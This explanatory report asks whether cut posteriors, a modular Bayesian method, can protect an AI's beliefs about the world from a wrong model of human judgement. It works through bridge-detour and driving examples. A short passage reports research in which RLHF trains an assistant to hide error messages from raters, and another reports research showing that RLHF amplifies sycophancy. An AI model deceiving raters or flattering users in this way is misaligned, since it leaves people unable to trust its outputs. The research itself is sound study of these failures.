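# Can modular inference protect an AI's beliefs about the world from a wrong model of human judgement?

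## What does it mean for an AI's model of human judgement to be misspecified?

Modular inference is a family of statistical methods for models that have one trustworthy part and one doubtful part. Ordinary methods let all the data shape every part of a model, while modular methods limit how much the data behind the doubtful part can change conclusions in the trustworthy part. Statisticians developed these methods for problems in statistics, but a similar division appears in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

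An AI system that acts on people's behalf has to learn both what the world is like and what people want. Its world model holds its beliefs about the state of the world and the effects of actions, such as whether the road is icy and whether braking now will stop the car. A thermometer gives fairly direct evidence about ice, but no instrument measures preferences. The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans write in an essay on learning values from behaviour that human values are "never directly observed". The system instead observes human judgements, meaning the choices, ratings, corrections and statements that people supply. To infer preferences from these, it needs a human model, which is an account of how people's preferences and beliefs produce their judgements. If that account is wrong, the system's inferences can be wrong too.

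### From choices to preferences

Bayesian statistics represents beliefs as probabilities and changes them by a single rule. Start with how plausible each hypothesis seemed before the data came in (the prior). Multiply by how probable the data would be if that hypothesis were true (the likelihood). Then rescale, so that the results add up to one. The outcome is the posterior:

P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data)

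This is Bayes' rule, and *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) gives a full introduction to what statisticians build on it. If the hypotheses are about preferences and the data are choices, the likelihood is the probability of each choice for a person with given preferences. A human model supplies these probabilities, so the rule cannot be applied without one.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the problem its standard form. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a numerical score for what happens, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning goes the other way: it starts from an agent's behaviour and infers the reward function that the agent is pursuing. Ng and Russell assumed optimal behaviour, and even then they found that many different reward functions fit the same conduct.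 (A reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour whatever optimal.)

People do not behave optimally, so most later work allows for mistakes. The usual device is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value to them:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The number β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. Suppose A is worth 1 to someone and B is worth 0. With β = 1, the weights are e¹ ≈ 2.72 for A and e⁰ = 1 for B, so the person picks A about 73% of the time. With β = 5, they pick A over 99% of the time, and with β = 0, they pick it half the time.

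An AI can use this formula in reverse to infer a person's values from their choices. Suppose it takes β to be 1 and starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that A is worth 1 more than B and that B is worth 1 more than A. Each time the person picks A, the odds on the first hypothesis go up by a factor of 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. Three such choices in a row bring the odds to about 20 to 1.

The same template covers more than picking from a menu. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how to read demonstrations, comparisons and physical corrections as choices from a set of options. Switching a robot off also fits, as a choice against letting it carry on. The template is also standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict which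 answer they will prefer. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, note that developers typically fix β at one value for all raters and comparisons.

### Why more data do not help

In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt calls a model well-specified if some setting of its parameters matches the true distribution of the data, and misspecified if no setting does. His example is a straight line fitted to points that lie on a curve. Suppose the curve is y = x². The best line has a slope of 1 if the data come from between x = 0 and x = 1, and a slope of 5 if they come from between x = 2 and x = 3. Neither is the true slope, because the curve has no single slope. At x = 3, the first line predicts that y is about 2.8, but the true value is 9. A million more points between 0 and 1 would make the estimate of the slope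 more precise without improving that prediction. Steinhardt distinguishes this from overfitting, a more familiar problem that more data does fix, in which a flexible model fits the noise in a small sample.

The same thing happens with preferences. Suppose a person slightly prefers B but tends to click whatever comes first on the screen, which is always A, and so chooses A 60% of the time. The AI from the example above considers only a preference of 1 for A or a preference of 1 for B. These hypotheses predict that the person will choose A 73% and 27% of the time, so both are wrong. But after a hundred choices, sixty for A and forty for B, the odds in favour of "prefers A" are e²⁰ to 1, or about 485 million to 1.

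Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved a general form of this result in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*. The posterior of a misspecified model gathers around the point in the model with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. The proof assumes independent observations from one fixed source, a prior that gives enough weight to the neighbourhood of that point, and a model that is not too complex. The divergence measures how much worse the model's probabilities predict the observations than the true probabilities do, on average per observation and on a logarithmic scale. In the example it is 0.04 for "prefers A" and 0.24 for "prefers B". For a finite list of hypotheses, as Sosa and colleagues explain, the probability of the closest one goes to 1, whether or not the truth is on the list.

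The posterior narrows as data accumulate, but its width is not a reliable guide even to where the closest point lies. According to *Variational bagging* (2025), a 95% range from such a posterior cannot in general be expected to contain that point 95% of the time, even in large samples. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) finds that the ranges may be too narrow or too wide, depending on the true distribution.

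Some misspecifications are harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a statistician who fits a regression curve on the assumption that the errors around it are normally distributed. Even if they are not, the estimate can still converge on the right curve under suitable conditions. A false assumption matters when it is needed to get from the data to the quantity being estimated. In preference learning it nearly always is, since the human model is the only link between the data and the preferences.

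There is a further difficulty, and I think it is the most important one for what follows, so it deserves its own example.

If the AI in the example considers every possible gap between A and B, not just two, the posterior settles on a gap of 0.41 in A's favour, which predicts A exactly 60% of the time. This fits the choices perfectly, but the inferred preference is still the reverse of the real one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a definition that covers this case. They treat a human model as a function from reward functions to behaviour, and count it as misspecified whenever it differs from the function that really produced the behaviour. So for a human model, "the process that produced the data" has to include the step from preference to choice, and a model can match the choices well and still get that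 step wrong.

### Ways a human model can be wrong

A better human model would shrink the problem but not remove it. A complete account of how preferences turn into behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science, and Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no realistic model will ever be free of misspecification. The errors come in several kinds.

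Some misspecifications concern what the person knows. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An AI that assumes people have full knowledge will infer that this person wanted a walk, not a drink. Lang, Foote and colleagues studied the same problem in RLHF in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In their example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. If the rater takes a clean screen as a sign of success, training rewards the assistant for hiding errors. They proved that when the rater sees only part of what happened and the training method ignores this, even unlimited comparisons can teach the system how good things look to the rater instead of how good they are. Their proof assumes Boltzmann rationality, which they call "false in practice", and they expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

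A model of human judgement can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) imagine a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will infer that they prefer flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the paper's simulations on small grid worlds, the median loss in performance was zero, but in the worst cases the robot's beliefs moved towards the opposite of the true reward.

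Planning creates a different problem. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. Steinhardt and Evans point out that the hypothesis "this person enjoys boring tasks" correctly predicts 99% of the actions. The true explanation could predict all of them, but only if the AI has the plan right in detail, and small mistakes about the plan can make it predict fewer actions correctly than the false explanation does.

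People also have biases. They discount the future unevenly, which is how Steinhardt and Evans explain procrastination, and they treat risks in ways that simple models leave out. Boltzmann rationality allows for error, but for any positive β, it predicts that people choose the better of two options more than half the time. In the Linda problem, which Horter and colleagues use as their opening example, people read about a politically active philosophy graduate. Most of them judge "bank teller and active feminist" more probable than "bank teller", although a conjunction can't be more probable than one of its parts. A system using this model with a positive β could account for these choices only by inferring that people value the wrong answer more. Boltzmann rationality also assumes too much of people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational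 person would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly before choosing among them at random.

Horter and colleagues tried to fix this by lowering β for judgements that a language model flagged as probably biased, and the chatbots they trained this way favoured biased answers less often. This is sensible, but it depends on the language model already being able to recognise the bias, and they needed a small set of labelled examples for each type of bias to correct that model's mistakes.

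Errors that many people share are the hardest to average away. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain that a larger sample averages out independent lapses that scatter around a stable preference, but does not remove a shift in one direction caused by working conditions such as prolonged stress. They hypothesise that stress has this effect and propose a way to test it, but report no data.

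There is some evidence for a different shared error, a tendency among raters to favour answers that agree with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) showed mathematically that if this tendency is strong enough, it passes into the learned reward even with unlimited data. They also took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and had publicly available reward models score 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. This measures the reward models and not the raters, so some of the tilt may come from reward models that cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

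### The question of protection

In all these cases the error distorts the AI's beliefs about what people want. It can also distort the AI's beliefs about the world, because an AI that updates every belief on all its data together can explain a puzzling human judgement by changing its world model. Statisticians call this kind of influence "feedback". In a model made of several modules, each with its own data and parameters, feedback is the effect of one module's data on another module's parameters, and the cut posterior is one way to remove it. AI researchers use the same word for the ratings and comparisons that people give, as in RLHF. From here on, this report calls those ratings and comparisons "human judgements" and uses "feedback" only in the statisticians' sense, except in the name RLHF. The question is whether blocking feedback from the human model can keep an AI's beliefs about the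 world sound when its model of people is wrong, and how much that protection would help if the AI then acts on the preferences it has inferred.

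## How can a wrong model of people change what an AI believes about the world?

People's behaviour depends on both the state of the world and what they want, so an AI that learns from it will learn about both at once. *Better together* (Jacob, Murray and colleagues, 2017) sets out the algebra for a statistical model made of two modules. The paper was written with air pollution, epidemics and drug trials in mind, but the algebra depends only on which data bear on which unknowns, so it also applies to a world model joined to a human model.

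### The joint posterior and its feedback term

Let w stand for the state of the world and v for a person's preferences. The sensor data S depend only on w, while the human judgements H depend on both w and v. Bayes' rule then gives the joint posterior:

P(w, v | S, H) ∝ P(S | w) P(w) × P(H | w, v) P(v)

The first two factors belong to the world model and the last two to the human model. To get the AI's beliefs about the world alone, add up the joint posterior over all possible preferences:

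P(w | S, H) ∝ P(w | S) × P(H | w)

where P(H | w) = the sum over v of P(H | w, v) P(v)

P(w | S) is what the AI would believe from its sensors alone. P(H | w), the feedback term, is the probability of the human judgements if the world were in state w, averaged over what the person might want.

Sometimes the feedback term makes no difference. If a person is as likely to order chocolate ice cream when a nearby bridge is safe as when it is not, P(H | w) has the same value for both states and cancels out when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. But if behaviour depends on the state, the term differs between states (unless the differences average out), and Bayes' rule requires the AI to use it. By the AI's own assumptions, leaving it out would waste evidence. Jacob and colleagues note that when every module is well specified, the joint posterior is the best way to learn about all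 the unknowns.

The AI gets P(H | w, v) from its human model. If that model is wrong, the AI can reach a false conclusion about the world even if its sensors are perfect and it understands perfectly how they work.

### Three drivers and a bridge

Suppose an AI estimates from its sensors that a bridge has a 10% chance of being unsafe. It then sees a driver take a detour instead of crossing. A driver might do this either because the bridge is unsafe or because they prefer the scenic route, which the AI thinks is true of 10% of drivers.

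The AI's human model assumes that drivers know what state the bridge is in. If it is unsafe, the model gives a 95% chance of a detour whatever the driver prefers. If it is safe, the chance is 5% for a driver who wants speed and 90% for one who wants scenery. Multiplying the starting probabilities by these chances and rescaling gives the joint posterior:

| Bridge | Driver wants | Before the detour | Chance of a detour | After the detour |
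|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Speed | 81% | 0.05 | 18.7% |
| Safe | Scenery | 9% | 0.90 | 37.4% |
| Unsafe | Speed | 9% | 0.95 | 39.5% |
| Unsafe | Scenery | 1% | 0.95 | 4.4% |

Because either explanation could account for the surprising observation, the AI has raised its probability that the bridge is unsafe from 10% to about 44%, and its probability that this driver likes scenery from 10% to about 42%.

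The feedback term gives the first of those numbers directly. It is 0.95 for an unsafe bridge and 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.135 for a safe one. The detour is therefore about seven times as probable if the bridge is unsafe, and the odds on "unsafe" rise from 1:9 to about 7:9.

Now two more drivers take the detour. The AI treats the three drivers as independent, each with their own preferences, so it multiplies the odds by seven for each driver. The odds reach about 39 to 1, a probability of about 97%.

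In fact the bridge is safe. All three drivers heard the same false rumour that it was not.

The AI suspects the bridge because an unsafe bridge would explain all three detours with one unlikely thing, whereas a safe bridge would require something fairly unlikely to have happened separately for each driver. If a single driver had taken the detour on three different days, the same model would have given only about a 57% probability that the bridge was unsafe, because one person's taste for scenery could explain all three trips. In this model the bridge is the only thing the three drivers have in common, so the AI will attribute the effects of anything else they share, such as a rumour, to the bridge.

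The harmful assumption is that drivers know the bridge's state. It rules out both mistakes by individual drivers and mistakes that several drivers share. Ruling out shared mistakes matters far more here. Suppose the AI instead allows a 5% chance, when the bridge is safe, that a driver has heard a false rumour and acts as if it were unsafe. If each driver hears rumours separately, three detours still raise the probability that the bridge is unsafe to about 95%. If there is a 5% chance of one rumour that reaches every driver, three detours raise it to only 68%, and further detours can't raise it above 69%.

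That ceiling exists because a rumour and an unsafe bridge would lead drivers to behave in exactly the same way. Once the AI has accounted for drivers who like scenery, the hundredth detour can't help it tell the two apart, so it would have to inspect the bridge. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, found the same pattern in data labelling for AI systems. In their example, an annotator prefers the longer of two chatbot answers, and two reviewers who share this preference for length approve the choice. A system that treats the approvals as independent grows more confident with each one. *JABER* proves that such a system can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label if the shared bias persists. It also identifies conditions under which repeated reviews cannot distinguish a correct label from a wrong one that the bias favours. Its remedy is to track the label and the bias together,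 and to switch to another kind of evidence when more reviews would not help.

A cut posterior deletes the feedback term, so the AI's estimate for the bridge would stay at 10%. The example is about a present fact, but the same reasoning applies to the dynamics (the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next) if an algorithm infers them partly from how people behave.

### When human judgements outweigh direct evidence

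On a logarithmic scale, the updating in the bridge example is simple addition:

log odds of "unsafe" = log odds from the sensors + number of detours × log 7.04

The sensors contribute a fixed amount, and each driver adds 1.95. If the risk based on sensor data had been one in a thousand, three detours would have raised it to about 26%. If it had been one in a million, ten detours would have raised it to 99.7%. So the effect is largest when direct data are sparse, human data are plentiful, and the model treats shared errors as independent. More sensor readings would help, but only if they arrive fast enough to keep pace with the detours.

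Jacob and colleagues give a numerical example, taken from earlier work, in which a large doubtful data set overwhelms a small good one. The task is to estimate a quantity whose true value is 0, using 100 trustworthy observations and another 1,000 that are biased upward by 1. The model includes a term for bias in the second set but assumes the bias is small, typically about 0.1. In their simulated data, the trustworthy observations averaged 0.06 and the biased ones averaged 1.04.

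The estimate from the trustworthy data alone is about 0.06, give or take 0.10. Calculated from the reported averages, the joint posterior is about 0.52, give or take 0.07, which is further from the truth but less uncertain. The joint posterior also predicted the trustworthy observations worse than the prior, which used no data. It scored −165, compared with −151 for the prior and −144.5 for the trustworthy module alone, where higher is better.

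The bias term helped somewhat. Because the model allows for a small error shared by all 1,000 doubtful observations, it gives them only about as much weight as 91 trustworthy ones. Without the term, the estimate would have been 0.95. But a model of people that allows for shared error will still mislead an AI if it greatly underestimates that error.

Jacob and colleagues also point out that a shared parameter can change its meaning. If the second module is misspecified, the parameter as it uses it may not match the one the first module defines. In the bridge example, "unsafe" starts out as a claim about the bridge's structure, but by the third detour it is closer to "whatever makes drivers turn off". That is worth estimating, but an engineer needs to know about the structure.

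Google Flu Trends is a real case in which large amounts of human behaviour gave a poor picture of the world. It estimated the level of flu from what people typed into a search engine. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) recounts news reports from February 2013 that its estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the figure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which it was built to predict. The case is an analogy rather than a test of the algebra, because the system was not a Bayesian model with two modules and Lazer and colleagues thought its large errors were mostly avoidable. Still, it had to infer a fact about the world from people's behaviour, and people may search for flu because they are ill or because they have just seen it in the news.

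All these errors in the human model were large. Economists who study how people learn from one another have found that whether a small error does little harm depends on where the behaviour comes from. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, first consider a single observer who watches a long series of independent actions. How often each action occurs depends directly on the state of the world, and the observer is slightly wrong about how. The observer ends up certain of a state close to the true one, and the smaller the error, the closer that state is.

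They then consider a large population in which each person gets one private clue about the state of the world and afterwards learns only by watching what other people do, which depends on both their beliefs and their tastes. If everyone is right about how tastes vary in the population, they all find the truth in the long run. But for any possible state, there is an arbitrarily small error about tastes that makes almost everyone certain of that state, whatever the truth is. Over time, people rely less on their private clues and more on other people's behaviour. That behaviour reflects the world only through beliefs that people have formed by watching each other, so it depends less and less on the actual state of the world. *Learning to Unlearn* (2025) models a related mistake, in which observers treat other people's actions as new, uncorrelated signals and quickly become confident in the wrong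 direction.

An AI that watches people from outside is more like the single observer, as long as those people keep checking the world for themselves. If they mostly copy one another, or take their beliefs from the AI, the AI is closer to the population. Frick and colleagues did not study AI systems, so this comparison is an inference from their model. It suggests that a slightly wrong model of people may do more than slight damage.

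### Why not ignore what people's behaviour says about the world?

Letting human behaviour affect the world model can still be useful, because people often see things that an AI cannot, and their reactions can be the best evidence the AI has.

Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *People as Sensors*, applied the idea to self-driving cars. Suppose the car ahead blocks your view of a crosswalk and then brakes. You might guess that someone is crossing. They wanted an automated car to make the same guess, and they used Bayes' rule to do it:

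P(map | sensors, driver's action) ∝ P(driver's action | map) × P(map | sensors)

The map is a grid that records which spots are occupied. P(driver's action | map) plays the same role as the feedback term in the bridge example, but here it makes the system work.

To learn that term, the researchers had five people drive in a simulator for about an hour each. This produced 1,440 encounters with a crosswalk, and in half of them a pedestrian stepped out from behind an obstacle. The researchers sorted the drivers' movements into ten typical patterns and used a fifth of the data to estimate how often each pattern went with each arrangement of the grid. They then scored the inferred maps against the true ones, based on the distance between matching cells, where zero is a perfect match. A standard mapping method scored 1.085 on average and theirs scored 0.169. The advantage was much smaller by the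 end of each encounter, when the standard method scored 0.377 and theirs scored 0.289.

They also tried the method on 346 short video clips of real crosswalk scenes. With no information about where a hidden pedestrian was, the system gave the true position a probability of 0.064. What happened next depended on what the driver did:

| Driver's action | Probability at the pedestrian's true position |
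|---|---|
| Stopped | 0.257 |
| Slowing down | 0.080 |
| Speeding up | 0.067 |
| Moving slowly | 0.027 |
| Moving fast | 0.002 |

A stopped car made the system rate the pedestrian's true position four times as probable, as the researchers hoped. A fast-moving car made it almost rule that position out, although a pedestrian was there. Afolabi and colleagues say that steady driving is weak evidence without more context, and that their data contained few examples of it. The bridge example suggests a further danger. A driver's lack of reaction is good evidence of an empty road only if the driver would have noticed a pedestrian, and a driver looking at a phone may not.

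Itkina, Mun and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors*, extended the method to several drivers at once, using traffic recorded at an intersection without traffic lights. A driver moving at constant speed may be in steady traffic or on an open road, so they trained a neural network to produce several possible maps for each driver, each with a probability. Their test set had 578 vehicles in the role of the automated car and 9,884 recorded stretches of driving by others. The new method classified 72.2% of the hidden cells correctly, against 68.2% for the earlier method adapted to several drivers. It did worse on occupied cells, with 66.0% correct against 83.4%, because the earlier method was more likely to label a cell occupied. Missing more of the occupied cells is a serious weakness if the aim is to avoid hitting anyone.

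In one of their scenes, four visible drivers have all stopped for the same hidden car. The system combines their reactions and assigns a high probability to something being there. The reasoning is the same as in the bridge example, but here the conclusion is correct. If the drivers had all stopped for some other shared reason, such as an ambulance siren behind them, the system could have assigned the same high probability to a car that did not exist.

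Itkina and colleagues use drivers' reactions to fill in only the map cells that the car cannot see for itself, because inferences from people are less precise than readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A wrong model of drivers therefore can't override the car's detection of an object in plain view. But this limit doesn't protect the hidden cells, where the car has no direct data to correct the model's errors. Drivers' reactions are also most useful in those cells, so a limit strict enough to remove the danger would also remove the benefit.

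The benefit can carry over from maps to actions. In *Occlusion-Aware Crowd Navigation Using People as Sensors*, Mun, Itkina and colleagues (2022) trained a robot to cross a simulated crowd of six people while seeing only three metres around it. It learned to infer hidden people from the movements of visible ones, and it reached its goal without a collision in 91% of test runs. Robots with the same limited view but without this training did so in 79% to 82% of runs, and a robot that could see everyone did so in 97%. The simulated people all followed the same collision-avoidance rule, so in these tests the robot never met anyone who behaved differently from the people it had learned from. The researchers also ran the system on a real robot, which avoided a hidden person after seeing three others suddenly turn, but they report no success rate for real crowds.

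The same issue arises more abstractly in assistance games, a theoretical model in which a human and an AI assistant share one reward function but only the human knows what it is. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) write in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that past analysis assumed both players could see the full state of the world. Such an assistant can't learn anything about the current state from the human's actions. Emmons and colleagues let each player see only part of the state, so the human's actions can reveal facts as well as preferences. They proved that a human who knows how the assistant behaves can form calibrated beliefs about the world, even if the assistant hides some information. (Beliefs are calibrated if things to which they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.) The same reasoning should let an assistant that knows exactly how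 the human behaves form calibrated beliefs too, but an assistant with a wrong model of the human would lose that guarantee.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an extreme case of an assistant's dependence on a human. In each round, the human sees a hidden state and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the state, then responds, and both receive the same reward. The abstract calls the hidden state a "latent state of the world", while the formal model treats it as the human's current preference. The mathematics is the same either way, because the state is simply something that only the human sees and that affects the reward.

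They give learning methods for both players and compare them with the best fixed pair of strategies the two could have chosen in hindsight. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what that pair would have earned. The total shortfall from this mark over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4), or to the square root of T if the players agree on a code beforehand. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

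The guarantee applies to a human who follows the paper's method, so it doesn't show that an assistant can cope with a wrong model of real people. It does show how much can depend on the human's action, which is the assistant's only clue to the current state before it has to respond. If there were ten equally likely states, each calling for a different response, an assistant that ignored the action would respond correctly one time in ten.

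## What does a cut posterior do, and when does it beat ordinary updating?

A cut posterior lets information flow in only one direction between the two parts of a model. The AI's beliefs about the world affect how it interprets people's behaviour, but that behaviour has no effect on its beliefs about the world. As before, w is the state of the world, v is what people want, S is the sensor data and H is the human judgements. Here are the two posteriors side by side:

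joint: P(w, v | S, H) = P(w | S, H) × P(v | w, H)

cut: P_cut(w, v | S, H) = P(w | S) × P(v | w, H)

Both lines have the same second factor, which is the probability that people have certain preferences, given what they did and that the world is in state w. The first factor differs because only the joint posterior uses the human judgements to estimate w. Jacob and colleagues obtain the same cut posterior by dividing the joint posterior by the feedback term P(H | w) and rescaling.

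### Drawing the world first

To compute a cut posterior, an AI can repeat two steps many times:

1. Draw a state of the world, using the sensor data alone.
2. Treat that state as true, and draw preferences that fit both it and the human judgements.

In the bridge example, the sensors give a 10% chance that the bridge is unsafe, and three drivers have taken a detour. Suppose the AI makes 10,000 draws. The bridge is unsafe in about 1,000 of them. Any driver would probably take a detour around an unsafe bridge, so the detour is not evidence about taste, and a given driver likes scenery in only 10% of these draws, or 100. The bridge is safe in the other 9,000 draws. A taste for scenery is then the most likely reason for a detour, and the driver has it in two thirds of these draws, or 6,000. Altogether, the driver likes scenery in 6,100 of the 10,000 draws, or 61%.

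After the same three detours, the joint posterior gives a 97% chance that the bridge is unsafe and an 11% chance that each driver likes scenery. The cut posterior keeps the chance that the bridge is unsafe at 10%, and would do so even after a thousand detours.

A simpler method replaces the first step with a single best estimate and treats it as certain. The best estimate from the sensors is that the bridge is safe, which puts the chance that each driver likes scenery at 67%. The cut posterior puts it at 61% because it also allows for the bridge being unsafe.

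That difference can be small or very large. *Cuts in Bayesian graphical models* (Plummer, 2015) used an example about cervical cancer and human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes it. One module used surveys to estimate how common high-risk HPV was in 13 countries. A second, more speculative module related those infection rates to cancer rates. About 98% of the uncertainty in the strength of that relationship came from uncertainty about the infection rates, so plugging in one estimate per country would have hidden nearly all of it. The choice between cut and joint inference also mattered, because the two posteriors for the strength of the relationship barely overlapped.

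Plummer also found a fault in the cut function of OpenBUGS, a widely used program for Bayesian modelling. The manual describes this function as "a kind of valve". Three of the program's sampling methods should have given the same answer on the HPV example, but Plummer got a different answer from each. The reliable approach is to draw many values for the first module and fit the second module separately for each. An AI would then have to refit its model of human judgement for every state of the world it draws, which could take a lot of computation.

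### From drug trials to general models

Researchers were cutting feedback before they had a theory of it. Drug models often have one part for what the body does to a drug, such as how quickly it clears the drug from the blood, and another for what the drug does to the body. Pompe and Jacob (2021) explain in *Asymptotics of cut distributions and robust modular inference using Posterior Bootstrap* that researchers generally understand the first part better, so they often fit it on its own and then use its estimates in the second.

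Bayarri, Berger and Liu treated this as a general problem in *Modularization in Bayesian analysis, with emphasis on analysis of computer models* (2009). They were concerned that Bayes' theorem can give suspect information too much influence over other sources, and studied the problem in three computer models of complex processes. Plummer later gave an explicit formula for the cut posterior in a model with two modules.

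In *Bayesian palaeoclimate reconstruction from zero-inflated count-compositional pollen data*, Menezes, Parnell and colleagues (2026) used a cut to estimate past climates from pollen in the bed of an Italian lake. They first learned how pollen depends on climate from 7,832 modern samples, for which weather records exist. They then used that relationship to interpret 924 fossil samples covering 132,000 years. A joint posterior would have let the fossil samples, whose climates nobody knows, revise the relationship. The cut prevented this, and it also let them fit the relationship once and reuse it instead of refitting the whole model for every new lake.

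Most of this work assumes two modules with an obvious boundary. Liu and Goudie (2024), in *A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference*, extended it to any model that can be drawn as a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. They divide the data into groups. From each group, they follow the arrows backwards and collect the unknown quantities that lead to it, stopping along each path at the first piece of data from outside the group. The result is a module that contains everything needed to learn from its own data. In the bridge example, the sensor data lead back to the state of the bridge, while the detours lead back to both the state of the bridge and the drivers' tastes. Both modules therefore include the state of the bridge, and the analyst has to decide which module comes first.

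Liu and Goudie also proved that the cut distribution is closer to the joint posterior, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, than any other distribution that blocks the feedback.

### Where the error goes

In the original story, the bridge is safe and all three drivers have heard a false rumour. The cut keeps their mistake out of the AI's beliefs about the bridge, but the AI still has to explain three detours. If the bridge is probably safe, the only explanation under its human model is that the drivers like the scenery, so the error moves from the world model to the inferred preferences.

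Now suppose the drivers were right and the bridge is unsafe. The cut gives the same answer as before, because it never lets the detours affect the AI's belief about the bridge. The AI stays 90% confident that a dangerous bridge is safe, and it also misunderstands the people who avoided it. It has ignored the kind of evidence that lets an automated car infer a hidden pedestrian from another driver's braking.

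A third possibility is that the bridge is safe and the drivers are three photographers out together for the view. The table compares which way each posterior leans in the three cases.

| What really happened | Joint posterior: 97% unsafe, 11% scenery | Cut posterior: 10% unsafe, 61% scenery |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bridge, false rumour | Wrong about the bridge, right about the drivers | Right about the bridge, wrong about the drivers |
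| Unsafe bridge, drivers knew | Right about both | Wrong about both |
| Safe bridge, three photographers | Wrong about both | Right about both |

Neither method is always better. The cut gives better beliefs about the bridge whenever the drivers share a reason for turning off that is unrelated to its condition.

The error does less harm if the suspect module has a parameter that can represent it. In the biased-data example from Jacob and colleagues, the second module had a parameter for the bias, whose true value was 1. The reported averages imply a bias of about 0.47 under the joint posterior and about 0.89 under the cut posterior. Here the cut improved the estimates of both the bias and the quantity itself. The model of the drivers has no parameter for rumours, so the rumour's effect distorts the estimates of their tastes.

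### What the protection depends on

A cut provably protects the trusted module under certain conditions. Frazier and Nott (2023), in *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference*, studied a model with a sound first module and a severely misspecified second one. As data accumulate, the cut posterior concentrates around the true value of the parameter that the modules share, while the joint posterior concentrates around the value that makes the whole model fit best, which may be different. *Modular Bayesian Inference for Partially Misspecified Mixtures with Uncertain Class Labels* has a similar result for models that sort observations into groups.

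 In that 2026 paper, estimates for the well-described groups converge on the truth however badly the model describes the others.

The first condition is that the trusted module is sound. Menezes and colleagues have to assume that plants responded to climate in the distant past as they do now. If that assumption is false, the cut stops the fossil samples from correcting it. Similarly, if a fault in the bridge sensors made every bridge look safe, no number of worried drivers could correct the AI's belief that the bridges were safe.

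The trusted module also needs enough data of its own, because a cut keeps out bad evidence without adding any good evidence. The theorems describe what happens as trustworthy data accumulate. If the AI gets one sensor reading and then nothing more, its estimate will stay at 10% whether or not the bridge is safe.

Finally, the boundary between modules has to be in the right place. If the "sensor data" include an inspection log, and the inspector marked the bridge as doubtful after hearing the same rumour as the drivers, the rumour would reach the AI's beliefs through the trusted module. Liu and Goudie's method can find the modules in a given graph, but someone has to draw the graph correctly first. Frazier and Nott (2022), in *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference*, describe the general definition of a module as an unsettled question.

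Even when a cut posterior is centred on the right values, it may be too wide or too narrow. Pompe and Jacob proved that its 95% ranges may not contain the true value 95% of the time, even if both modules are correct. This happens when the modules use related data, such as different measurements of the same people, because the cut does not account for the connection between them. Pompe and Jacob's formulas place the problem in the second module's ranges, since the first module's ranges still have the right coverage in large samples if that module is correct. An AI would face this problem if it used the same driving records to learn both how cars respond to braking and what drivers want. Its beliefs about braking could be well calibrated while its beliefs about drivers were too confident or not confident enough.

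Pompe and Jacob's remedy is to refit the model many times, giving the observations different random weights each time. If the modules share data, each observation gets the same weight in both, which preserves the dependence between them. They proved that the resulting ranges have the right coverage in large samples. If the model is misspecified, however, that coverage is for the model's best-fitting value, which may not be the true value.

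No published work appears to have applied a cut posterior to learning human values. The theorems are established for statistical models, and applying them to an AI's world model and human model is an inference from the shared structure.

### Small errors favour the joint posterior

The case for cutting is weaker if the human model is only slightly wrong. Suppose an AI has 100 trustworthy observations of some quantity and 1,000 doubtful ones. Each observation has a standard deviation of 1, and the doubtful ones are all too high by the same amount, b.

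If the AI uses only the trustworthy observations, its average squared error is 1/100, or 0.01. If it pools all 1,100, random error falls to 1/1,100, or about 0.0009, but the bias adds (10b/11)². Pooling is therefore better when b is below about 0.105, and cutting is better when b is above it.

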